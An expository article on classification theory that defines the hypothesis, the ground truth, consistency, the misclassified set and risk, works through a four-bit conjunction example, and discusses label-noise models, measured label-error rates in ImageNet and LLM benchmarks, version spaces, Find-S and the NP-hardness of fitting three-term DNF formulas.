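# Hypothesis functions, ground truth and training-set consistency in classification, and how adversarial risk is defined from them

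## Hypothesis, ground truth, training set, misclassified set and risk

Classification is the task of sorting inputs into categories, such as labeling an email as spam or not spam. In supervised learning, an algorithm receives a collection of inputs with their categories and outputs a rule for classifying new inputs. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how often such rules are wrong. Its classical results concern inputs drawn at random, while the younger field of adversarial machine learning studies inputs or training data that someone has tampered with.

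An adversarial example is an ordinary input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is an image and the change is too small for a person to see. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists work from 2004 on linear spam filters among the early cases. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks.

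A theorem requires exact definitions of "slightly" and "wrong". "Wrong" is usually defined by comparing the ground truth, a function that gives every input its correct label, with the hypothesis, a function produced by a learning algorithm. The inputs on which the two functions disagree form a set, and the probability that an input falls in that set measures how bad the hypothesis is. These terms are older than the interest in adversarial examples and are still in use. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), for example, sets out its problem with a hypothesis function, a ground truth and an empirical loss.

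### The basic objects

An instance x is a single input that needs a label. Labels are categories, and much of the theory uses only two, positive (1) and negative (0). Instances are drawn at random from a probability distribution D, which describes the environment, for example how common each kind of email is. The learner does not know D.

The ground truth is the function c that gives every instance, including unseen ones, exactly one correct label. The hypothesis is the function h that a learning algorithm outputs as its estimate of c. Before the algorithm sees any data, its designer usually fixes a hypothesis class, which is a collection of candidate functions such as all straight-line boundaries or all neural networks of a certain shape.

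A training set is a finite list of labelled instances, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which each pair is generated independently by drawing x from D and setting y = c(x). This procedure assumes that the training instances come from the same distribution as the instances the hypothesis will later classify, and that the recorded label y is always the correct label c(x).

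Most of the theory uses the 0-1 loss to score a hypothesis. This loss is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 if they agree. Its average over the training set is the empirical risk, also called the training error, which is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. A hypothesis is consistent if its empirical risk is zero, meaning that it gives every training example its recorded label.

The misclassified set, or error region, is the set of all instances on which h and c differ:

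E = {x : h(x) ≠ c(x)}.

The risk of h is the probability that an instance drawn from D falls in E. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give "generalization error" and "true error" as synonyms. Risk is also the expected 0-1 loss on a fresh example, if the example's label is correct. If some recorded labels are wrong, the same expectation measures only how often h differs from the recorded labels. Diochnos calls this the disagreement rate and uses "risk" only when the labels are correct.

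A learner can compute the empirical risk from the training set but not the risk, which depends on D and c, and the learner has neither. In their textbook chapter *Machine Learning*, Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan identify a two-label function with the set of instances it labels positive. The misclassified set is then the symmetric difference of the sets for the hypothesis and the ground truth, meaning the instances that belong to exactly one of them, and the empirical risk is the share of training points that lie inside it. So when the labels are correct, a consistent hypothesis is one whose misclassified set contains no training points, though that set may still be large.

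### Agreement on the training set

Theoretical work on adversarial examples sometimes also assumes that, after training, h(x) = c(x) for every training instance x. Gong and Deng (2021) do so in *Universal adversarial examples and perturbations for quantum classifiers*, which is about classifiers that run on quantum computers and take quantum states as inputs. These states can also encode ordinary data such as images. Gong and Deng write ρ for an instance and t for the ground truth, and suppose that after training "the hypothesis function matches the ground truth function on the training set". They define the misclassified set as all ρ with h(ρ) ≠ t(ρ), and the risk as the probability of that set. The same definitions apply to classical classifiers.

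The equation h(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ) combines two claims. The first is that the algorithm has fitted the recorded labels, so h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and the second is that those labels are correct, so yᵢ = c(xᵢ). Anyone can check the first by running h on the training set, but checking the second requires access to c, which the training set alone cannot provide. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) assumes that every state in its dataset is correctly labelled, but leaves the classifier's accuracy to be measured. If a recorded label is wrong, a hypothesis that fits it misclassifies that instance and therefore violates the equation.

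Assuming that a classifier fits every training label is also an idealisation, and the classifiers in the same work's experiments do not meet it. Gong and Deng trained eight quantum classifiers to distinguish two phases of a simple model of a magnet. Their supplement gives accuracies between 91.7 and 95.5 per cent on a training set of 300 examples, so none of the eight matched the ground truth on the whole training set. The definitions of misclassified set and risk still apply, because they hold for any h, whether or not it fits its training set. Their theorem about inputs that fool several classifiers at once does not need the assumption either, since it depends on how large the misclassified sets are and not on where the training points lie. They do use the assumption to derive a lower bound on the average risk of a classifier that has fitted its training set.

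Liu and Wittek (2019) had already given nearly the same definitions in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*: a ground truth that is "not generally directly accessible", a hypothesis class of accessible guesses at it, a misclassified set, and the risk as that set's probability. Their definitions assume nothing about the training set. Their results need a risk greater than zero, which they remark is almost always the case when a classifier comes from examples and not from first principles. This seems right, and it is compatible with Gong and Deng's assumption. A classifier can be perfect on a finite training set and still have a positive risk, because the risk concerns every instance that D can produce.

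Symbols vary from one work to the next, which can make near-identical definitions look different.

| Object | Gong and Deng | Liu and Wittek | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance, x | ρ | σ | x |
| Ground truth, c | t | c | f |
| Hypothesis, h | h | h | h |
| Distribution, D | μ | μ | D |
| Misclassified set, E | E | M | no symbol of its own |
| Risk, D(E) | μ(E) | μ(M) | L(h) |

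### A running example

Let the instances be the 16 strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, all equally likely. Write x₁ for the first bit of a string, x₂ for the second, and so on. The ground truth is

c = x₁ AND x₂,

so a string is positive exactly when it starts with 11, and its last two bits make no difference. The training set contains one positive example, 1111, and three negative ones, 0111, 1011 and 0000. From these four examples a learning algorithm outputs

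h = x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄.

The hypothesis h agrees with c on all four training examples, so its empirical risk is zero. Both are positive on 1111 because every bit is 1. c is negative on 0111 because the first bit is 0, on 1011 because the second bit is 0, and on 0000 because both are 0. h is negative on these three strings because each contains a zero. The recorded labels are also correct, so h satisfies Gong and Deng's assumption in full.

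It is still the wrong function. The ground truth is positive on 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, while h is positive on 1111 alone. The misclassified set is therefore

E = {1100, 1101, 1110},

and since each string has probability 1/16, the risk is 3/16, or 18.75 per cent.

Both functions are monotone conjunctions, that is, ANDs of some of the variables with no NOTs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use this family to compare definitions of adversarial risk, and they give a formula for the ordinary risk that confirms the count. Suppose that h and c have m variables in common, that c has u further variables which h lacks, and that h has w further variables which c lacks. When all bit strings are equally likely, the risk is

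(2^w + 2^u − 2) / 2^(m+u+w).

If any shared variable is 0, h and c are both negative, so they can disagree only when all m shared variables are 1, which has probability 1/2^m. In that case, they disagree when one function's extra variables are all 1 and the other's are not. The probability that c's extra variables are all 1 while h's are not is (1/2^u)(1 − 1/2^w), and the probability of the reverse is (1/2^w)(1 − 1/2^u). Adding the two and multiplying by 1/2^m gives the formula. In the running example, m = 2, u = 0 and w = 2, so the risk is (4 + 1 − 2)/16 = 3/16.

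The length of the strings does not appear in the formula. If the instances were strings of a hundred bits, with the same c and h, the misclassified set would contain an enormous number of strings, but the risk would still be 3/16. Adding more superfluous variables to h would not raise the risk by much, because with c = x₁ AND x₂ and w superfluous variables, the risk is (1/4)(1 − 1/2^w), which is always less than 1/4.

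### What the risk leaves out

Risk is the probability mass of the misclassified set. It omits much about the set, and the most serious omission for adversarial examples is the set's location.

Another hypothesis, which differs from c on 0001, 0110 and 1100, also fits all four training examples and has the same risk as the learned h, 3/16. The two are therefore equally reliable on strings drawn at random from D. They differ when an adversary can flip one bit of 0000, which both label correctly. With the learned h, the adversary cannot cause an error, because the nearest misclassified string, 1100, is two flips away. With the other hypothesis, flipping the last bit gives 0001, which is misclassified. The two risks are equal despite this difference because the definition of risk does not use distance, whereas every version of adversarial risk does.

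Risk also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. All three of h's errors are positive strings that it labels negative. Only four strings are positive, so h misses three quarters of them. A rule that labels every string negative has a risk of 4/16, only slightly higher than h's 3/16. If the positive strings stood for cases of a rare disease, few doctors would call h a good test, even though it is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

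Risk depends on the distribution as well as the hypothesis. Suppose a string began with 11 with probability 1/2, and the four such strings were equally likely. Each would then have probability 1/8, and the risk of h would double to 3/8, although the misclassified set would still contain the same three strings.

### Continuous inputs

With 16 strings, agreement with the training set puts a weak limit on the risk. The misclassified set cannot contain any of the four training strings, so it has at most 12 strings, and the risk is at most 12/16.

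When inputs are continuous, being correct on the training set may not lower a hypothesis's risk at all. Suppose each instance is a point in a square and D is uniform over the square. Any finite set of points then has probability zero, so requiring h to be correct on the training points removes finitely many points from the misclassified set without reducing that set's probability. In the extreme case, h labels every training point correctly and every other point incorrectly, so its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1.

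Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a less contrived example, in which the task is to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. The papayas are spread uniformly over a square of area 2, and the tasty ones are those in an inner square of area 1. The predictor returns the recorded label if a papaya with the same colour and softness is in the training set, and "not tasty" otherwise. It makes no training errors on any sample. But it predicts "tasty" at only finitely many points, so it is wrong on almost all of the inner square, and its risk is 1/2 however large the sample. The textbook points out that this predictor, which may seem artificial as a lookup table, can also be represented quite naturally by a polynomial.

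The learned h in the running example is a predictor of this kind, since it is positive only on 1111, the one string labelled positive in the training set. Memorising the positives and rejecting everything else gives a risk of 3/16 with 16 instances, but on the island the risk equals the probability of the entire positive region.

So agreement with the ground truth at finitely many points does not by itself limit the risk. In the standard theory, a guarantee comes from drawing the sample at random and restricting the hypothesis class in advance. Some restrictions are too loose to help. For example, the class of all functions that are positive at only finitely many points still contains the papaya memoriser. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David contrast this class with the class of axis-aligned rectangles, where choosing a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk does come with a guarantee.

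### Realizable problems, proper and improper learners

A problem is realizable when some hypothesis in the class has zero risk. The running example is realizable if its hypothesis class consists of all monotone conjunctions, because c is one.

Realizability depends on the class, the ground truth and the distribution, while consistency depends on one hypothesis and one training set. If a problem is realizable, the class contains a hypothesis with zero risk, which with probability one makes no mistakes on a random, correctly labelled sample. The lowest attainable empirical risk is then zero, so an algorithm that minimises empirical risk outputs a consistent hypothesis. That hypothesis may still have nonzero risk, because x₁ AND x₂ and the four-variable h both make no errors on the training data and the algorithm could output either. A class can also contain a consistent hypothesis when the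 problem is not realizable. For example, a class whose only member is the four-variable h contains a hypothesis that fits all four examples, but the problem is not realizable with that class.

Diochnos distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of realizability. In the weaker form, c and D are fixed and some hypothesis has zero risk under D. Such a hypothesis can differ from c on instances that D never produces. For example, if D never produced 1100, 1101 or 1110, the four-variable h would have zero risk despite being a different function from c. The stronger form requires, for each possible c, one hypothesis with zero risk under every distribution. That hypothesis must equal c everywhere, because if the two differed on any instance, a distribution that always produced that instance would give the hypothesis a risk of 1. Diochnos adopts the stronger form, so the hypothesis class must contain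 every function that could be the ground truth. The distinction matters once an adversary can alter instances, since an altered instance may well be one that D never produces.

A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any function, and the class then serves only as a standard of comparison. The algorithm in the running example behaved as a proper learner for monotone conjunctions. A lookup table that is positive on 1111 and 1100 and negative elsewhere also fits the four examples, but no conjunction computes it, so only an improper learner could output it. Diochnos defines proper learning slightly differently, as learning in which every available hypothesis belongs to the concept class, the collection of functions from which the ground truth comes. In the running example both classes are the monotone conjunctions, so the two definitions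 agree.

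## Where the ground truth comes from and how often labels are wrong

The definitions so far take the ground truth c as given, but in practice someone has to supply it. Writers on classification use "ground truth" to mean a function, a probability, or the labels people gave the data. The choice matters because a hypothesis can do perfectly against one of these and badly against another.

### A function, a probability or a record

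The deterministic ground truth is the function c from the previous section. This definition assumes that each instance contains enough information to determine its one correct label, as a four-bit string does when its first two bits determine the label.

A function that labels every papaya correctly from its colour and softness may not exist, because two fruits can match on both and still taste different. A probabilistic ground truth allows for this. The distribution D produces instances and labels together, and each instance x has a probability p(x) of having a positive label. Diochnos mentions that this is the usual setup in agnostic learning, where the learner looks for the best hypothesis in its class without assuming that a perfect one exists.

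If p(x) = 0.8 for some kind of papaya, predicting "tasty" for that kind is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and predicting "not tasty" is wrong 80 per cent. The Bayes classifier chooses the more likely label for each instance, which gives the lowest possible error rate. This rate, the average of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), is called the Bayes error. If half of all papayas have p(x) = 0.8 and the other half have p(x) = 0.1, the Bayes error is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. No classifier that uses only colour and softness can do better, however much data it is trained on. A deterministic ground truth is the special case in which p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the Bayes error is zero.

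Real datasets contain only the labels that annotators recorded, not c or p. Using these labels as ground truth assumes that they match c, or come close enough to stand in for it. Whether they do depends on how they were produced. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images are a standard test for image classifiers. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), an image that shows several objects typically got its label from the search query that retrieved it, and that label often does not name the most prominent object.

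Asking more people to label each image helps, but their votes are still opinions, not p(x). For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a later project gathered about 50 votes per image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) takes the most common vote as the truth, and by that standard 0.8 per cent of the recorded labels are wrong. Suppose 30 of 50 people see a cat in a blurry picture and 20 see a dog. The vote share for "cat" is 0.6 even though the animal was either a cat or a dog, because the share depends on who voted and how blurry the picture was.

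### When no function c exists

Besides missing information, c can fail to exist because an image has several correct labels, or none. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found objects from more than one class in 33.3 per cent of the images. Another 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Exam questions for language models can have a similar problem when they leave out an assumption that the answer depends on. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the lowest energy of a quantum system without saying which of two conventions defines the energy, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question on metal fatigue whose reference answer assumes ten million load cycles. One million is an equally standard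 choice, but a model that uses it is marked wrong.

Changing the problem can often make the correct answer a function of the input again. In the energy question, an expert added the missing convention. Volkov and colleagues let the correct answer be a set of classes, so that a classifier is right if it names any of them. If the labels are random given x, one can define c as the Bayes classifier, provided p(x) is never exactly 1/2. The misclassified set and the risk are then well defined again, but a hypothesis with zero risk will still disagree with fresh labels at a rate equal to the Bayes error. Perturbed inputs add another difficulty because nobody has recorded labels for them.

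### Risk and disagreement rate

Diochnos describes the source of examples as an oracle, a procedure that returns a labelled example each time the learner calls it. An honest oracle always gives the label c(x), while a faulty one may give a different one. A hypothesis has a separate disagreement rate for each oracle.

In Diochnos's definition of learning under noise, the training examples come from a faulty oracle, but the learner succeeds only if its hypothesis has low risk, measured against the correct labels. The ground truth has zero risk, but its disagreement rate with the oracle's labels equals the share of those labels that are wrong. Testing a hypothesis on wrong labels also measures a disagreement rate, so a hypothesis could get a perfect score only by repeating every one of the annotators' mistakes.

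### Models of label noise

Calculating risk from a disagreement rate requires a model of how labels go wrong. In the models that Diochnos compares, a coin toss for each example determines whether its label can be changed. This random selection distinguishes noise from a poisoning attack, in which an adversary chooses which examples to change, up to a limit.

Under random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, each instance's label flips with the same probability η. The rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels contain no information.

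Under Massart noise, the label of each instance x flips with probability η(x), which varies across instances but never exceeds a fixed bound below 1/2. This model suits labels from human annotators, who find some instances harder than others. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) adds that such noise can represent ambiguity as well as random error.

Under malicious label noise, for each example, an adversary has probability η of being allowed to flip the label. Its choice may depend on earlier examples, so the labels are no longer independent. The adversary cannot change the instance, and learning would be far harder if it could replace both the instance and the label. Diochnos proves a version of Kearns and Li's theorem that no learner can guarantee a risk below ε once such an adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target risk of 10 per cent, that is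 about 9 per cent of the examples. When noise affects only the labels, learners with enough data can tolerate any noise rate below 1/2.

Under Massart noise, the label of x equals c(x) with probability 1 − η(x), which is more than 1/2, so c is the Bayes classifier and the Bayes error is the average of η(x). Conversely, a probabilistic ground truth p(x) that stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 is equivalent to Massart noise around its own Bayes classifier. Because the two descriptions produce the same data, no number of examples can show whether annotators sometimes err or the world is sometimes random. Finding out requires knowing how the labels were produced.

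### Why random noise keeps hypotheses in order

Suppose random classification noise has rate η and a hypothesis h has risk R. There are two ways for h to disagree with a recorded label:

- The label is right and h is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R.
- The label is wrong and h is right, which has probability η(1 − R).

If both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two cases gives

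disagreement rate = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

Since η is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with a higher risk always has a higher disagreement rate. Random noise therefore raises every disagreement rate and narrows the gaps between them, but it does not change their order. This holds even if the hypothesis class does not contain c.

In the running example, the learned h has a risk of 3/16, so with η = 0.1 its disagreement rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/16 = 0.25. The table compares h with the ground truth and with the rule that labels every string negative.

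| Hypothesis | Risk | Disagreement rate, η = 0.1 | Disagreement rate, η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Learned h | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Always negative | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The order is unchanged at η = 0.4, but the gaps are a fifth of their original size, so a learner needs a larger sample to detect them. In the bound that Diochnos derives for a finite hypothesis class, the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4.

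The two cases in the derivation also show what share of a hypothesis's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the labels. For a given η, this share grows as the hypothesis becomes more accurate. With η = 0.1, wrong labels account for 0.1 × 13/16 = 0.081 of the learned h's apparent error rate of 0.25, or about a third. For a hypothesis with a risk of 1 per cent, they would account for more than 90 per cent of the apparent errors.

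Under Massart noise, however, a hypothesis with higher risk can have a lower disagreement rate. Suppose the labels of 1100, 1101 and 1110, the three strings that the learned h gets wrong, each flip with probability 0.4, and no other label ever flips. The learned h then disagrees with the recorded label with probability 3 × 0.6/16 = 0.1125. A lookup table that is wrong only on 0000 has a third of the risk, but its disagreement rate is (1 + 3 × 0.4)/16 = 0.1375. The learned h has the lower rate because the noise falls on the strings it gets wrong. The ground truth still has the lowest rate of all, 0.075, because every label is more likely to be right than wrong.

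Malicious label noise can reorder imperfect hypotheses in the same way. But an adversary who wants some h to look as good as c can do no better, on average, than flip every label it gets the chance to flip among the examples that h misclassifies, and random noise already flips those labels. This fits Diochnos's result that minimising disagreements needs no more data under malicious label noise than under random noise.

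If the noise is random and the class contains c, researchers can estimate the noise rate η from the data. The lowest disagreement rate that any hypothesis can have is then η, so the lowest rate on a large sample is an estimate of it. For photographs, nobody knows a class that contains c, and nobody has shown that the noise is random, so researchers have to recheck the labels to estimate the error rate.

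### Checking test sets by hand

The best-known early survey, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Classifiers first flagged items for which a model that had not trained on the item gave the recorded label a low probability and another label a high one. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of them in the largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, the workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3 per cent and ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw (doodles). The rate for ImageNet was 5.83 per cent. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items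 that were not flagged.

To see what the method had missed, Northcutt and colleagues ran a slower review of 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged and half not. At least two expert reviewers judged each image, choosing the recorded label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither. They spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers, and looked up any class they did not know. They still agreed on only 77 per cent of the images. All the reviewers then went through the rest together until they settled on one answer for each. The reviewers were not zoologists or engineers, so some of the disagreement may have come from classes they did not know well.

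The review found errors in 16 per cent of the unflagged images, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20 per cent. More than half of those errors, however, are images for which both labels are right. If only images with a wrong recorded label count as errors, the same figures give roughly 9 per cent overall.

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet classifiers before and after removing the label errors and found their ranking largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking reversed. The model ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last rose to first. Some of this reversal is unavoidable, since a prediction cannot match both the old label and the new one. But they also calculated that, with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made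 up about 9 per cent of the test set instead of 2.9 per cent.

### ImageNet relabelled in full

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators check all 50,000 validation images, rather than only those a classifier had flagged as suspect. Helped by model suggestions, the annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They found about 12 per cent of the original labels to be wrong, including the 3.8 per cent of images with no valid class.

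Guo compared this relabelling with one that Beyer and colleagues made in 2020. After excluding images on which the annotators were unsure, Guo puts the error rate at 11.1 per cent by the newer relabelling and 15.7 per cent by the older. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of images. The 14 per cent on which they differ is more than the newer one marks as mislabelled, and the figures imply that both reject the original label on only about 6 per cent. Even a careful relabelling does not establish the ground truth, and ImageNet has no exact error rate until someone fixes a rule for what counts as an error.

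Guo also looked at the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and found that 61 per cent of them had a wrong label. The noise formula predicts this pattern for good classifiers. A difficult test built by keeping the items that current models fail may therefore contain many wrong labels.

In the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, the new labels raised accuracy by five to six percentage points for general-purpose models that handle both images and text, but by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Part of the difference comes from the new scoring, which accepts a label for any object in the picture. Of the ten models, the top two and the bottom three kept their ranks, while the five in between, which had started within 2.2 points of one another, all changed rank.

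The published counts also show that ImageNet's errors are not random. The most accurate model, EVA-02, matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that have a valid class. The original label is correct on 43,964 of those images, and EVA-02 matched it on only about 42,570 of them. So EVA-02 also matched at least 1,370 labels that the annotators judged wrong, about a third of all the wrong labels on images with a valid class. If the wrong labels were picked at random from the other 999 classes, a classifier would match about one in a thousand of them. In some of these cases the new label may be the mistaken one, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. EVA-02 has evidently learned some of the patterns in the original labelling errors, so its score on the original labels overstates how well it recognises objects.

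### Language-model benchmarks

In a question-answering benchmark, the answer key serves as the recorded labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for faulty keys using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models usually match the key more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged the 874 questions where weaker models matched it more often. Of these, 81 per cent had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, which would put the overall rate between 6 and 7 per cent. A language model made these judgements, so any error that models share would go unnoticed.

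They traced many of the errors to older datasets, whose mistakes had been copied into later benchmarks. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answer keys, while its peers agreed with 38 per cent. EVA-02 behaves similarly on ImageNet. Land and Bikel think the reward model may have been trained on overlapping data or tuned too closely to the benchmark.

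Ansari and colleagues had physicists review six physics benchmarks. Of 308 error cases, the physicists attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading software and 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks they reviewed only questions that a strong model had repeatedly failed, so these shares are not error rates for whole benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives a figure closer to a whole-benchmark error rate, reporting wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions by academic experts.

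Correcting labels raises models' scores more reliably than it changes their rankings. After the physicists' review, the order of three leading models changed on two of the six benchmarks, although the scores before and after come from somewhat different sets of questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model audited 612 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed on them. A second reviewer, assigned to defend the answer keys, failed to overturn the model's objections to 125 of them. Dropping those 125 questions raised the accuracy of each of twelve models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which concerns identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, finds that label noise determines the ranking once systems score above 90 per cent.

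In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam with subject experts, using models' answers as a cross-check. They accepted 668 questions as released and revised 1,143, sometimes only to correct the worked solution. On the full set of text questions, each model scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher after the revisions, and no model overtook another. But on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

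Zhai and colleagues marked the remaining 689 questions, or 28 per cent of the exam, as uncertain. Their reasons include missing assumptions, a need for outside references and disagreements between experts that the review could not resolve. Until someone settles the correct answer to one of these questions, comparing a model's answer with the key can't show whether the question belongs in the model's misclassified set.

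## Hypotheses that fit every training label and how they are found

A realizable problem with correct labels usually has many consistent hypotheses, and a learning algorithm has to return one of them.

### The version space

The version space is the set of all hypotheses in a class that are consistent with the training set. Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in the 1970s, and the 1997 textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes it as containing every plausible version of the function to be learned.

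The simplest way to find the version space is to list every hypothesis in the class and cross out each one that gets a training example wrong. There are 16 monotone conjunctions on four-bit strings, counting the empty one, which labels everything positive. The positive example 1111 eliminates none of them, since every monotone conjunction is positive on it. The negative example 0111 has a 0 only in its first position, so it eliminates the 8 conjunctions that don't contain x₁. The negative example 1011 then eliminates the 4 that don't contain x₂, and the negative example 0000 eliminates none of the 4 that remain.

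| Consistent hypothesis | Strings it misclassifies | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | none | 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | 1100, 1101 | 1/8 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄ | 1100, 1110 | 1/8 |
| x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄ | 1100, 1101, 1110 | 3/16 |

The last two columns depend on the ground truth. If the ground truth were the four-variable conjunction, the four training strings would have the same labels, but the four-variable hypothesis would have zero risk and x₁ AND x₂ would have a risk of 3/16. So the training set gives no reason to prefer any of the four hypotheses.

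The training set does determine the labels of most strings. All four hypotheses are positive on 1111 and negative on the 12 strings that do not begin with 11. Nine of those 12 are not in the training set, but a learner can label them with certainty if it is given that the ground truth is a monotone conjunction. The hypotheses disagree only on 1100, 1101 and 1110. If the learner could query one more label, 1101 would be a good choice, because two of the four hypotheses are positive on it and two are negative, so either answer halves the version space. A second query, 1110, would then identify the ground truth.

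All of this depends on having restricted the class. Without that restriction, there are 65,536 functions from four-bit strings to two labels, and 4,096 of them fit the four training examples. A vote among the functions in this larger version space is tied on every unseen string, because each function that labels the string positive has a counterpart that differs only in labeling it negative. Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. The assumptions that break the tie are called the learner's inductive bias.

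A single wrong label can also remove the ground truth from the version space. Adding 1101 to the training set with the wrong label, negative, would rule out both the ground truth and x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄. The two remaining hypotheses would still fit every recorded label, so the learner would have no sign of the error.

### Find-S

Listing the class is hopeless for larger problems, since 100 variables already give 2¹⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions. The algorithm Find-S goes straight to one member of the version space. Diochnos and colleagues give a version for monotone conjunctions:

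1. Start with the conjunction of all the variables.
2. For each positive example, delete every variable that is 0 in it.
3. Skip the negative examples.
4. Output the variables that are left.

In the running example, the algorithm starts with x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄. The only positive example, 1111, contains no zeros, so the algorithm deletes nothing. It skips the negative examples 0111, 1011 and 0000 and returns its starting conjunction as the learned h. With one more positive example, 1100, it would have deleted x₃ and x₄ and returned the ground truth, x₁ AND x₂.

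Find-S can safely ignore the negative examples when the labels are correct and the ground truth is a monotone conjunction. Every positive example has a 1 in each variable of the ground truth, so Find-S never deletes one of those variables. Its hypothesis therefore contains all of them and cannot be positive where the ground truth is negative. Its only errors are false negatives, such as the three strings that h gets wrong.

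Find-S always returns the most specific consistent conjunction, the one that is positive on the fewest strings. An algorithm that returned the most general one would have output x₁ AND x₂ here and made no errors, but only because the ground truth happens to be at that end of the version space. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, separate the choice of which classifiers to consider from the choice of how to break ties among those that fit equally well. Anyone who minimises training error has to make both. Find-S breaks ties by an explicit rule, whereas with neural networks the tie-breaking is a by-product of the training procedure and is much harder to describe.

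The rule can produce a hypothesis very different from the ground truth. Diochnos and colleagues ran Find-S on random strings of 100 bits, with 7,232 training examples per run. When the ground truth had at most 8 variables, Find-S always recovered it exactly. When it had 20 or more, fewer than one string in a million was positive, so the training set almost never contained a positive example and Find-S returned a hypothesis with all 100 variables. The average risk was still below 0.0001, because labelling nearly everything negative is almost always right when positives are that rare.

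### When exact fitting is cheap and when it is hard

Find-S reads each example once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the training set. It also detects when no monotone conjunction fits the training set. If its output labels a negative example positive, every monotone conjunction that fits the positive examples makes the same mistake.

Finding a consistent hypothesis is hard for a slightly richer class, the three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. Each is an OR of three conjunctions, whose variables may be negated. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed that finding a consistent formula of this kind is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including thousands for which none is known. Their proof turns a graph-colouring problem into a training set. The problem is to decide whether the vertices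 of a graph can each get one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

For a graph with n vertices, the instances are strings of n bits. Each vertex becomes a positive example with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere. Each edge becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two ends and 1s elsewhere. A triangle gives the positives 011, 101 and 110 and the negatives 001, 010 and 100.

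Suppose a valid colouring exists. For each colour, take the conjunction of the variables of all vertices that do not have that colour. A red vertex's example satisfies the red conjunction, because its single 0 is on a variable that the conjunction omits. No edge has two red ends, so every edge's example has a 0 on some variable in the red conjunction and does not satisfy it. The same holds for the other two colours, so the OR of the three conjunctions fits the training set.

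Now suppose that some three-term formula fits. Colour each vertex according to a conjunction that its example satisfies. If both ends of an edge got the same colour, their examples would satisfy the same conjunction. That conjunction could not contain either end's variable, and it could not contain a negated variable because the two strings have no 0 in the same place. The edge's example would then satisfy the conjunction too, contradicting its negative label. So the colouring is valid, and fitting the training set is at least as hard as colouring the graph.

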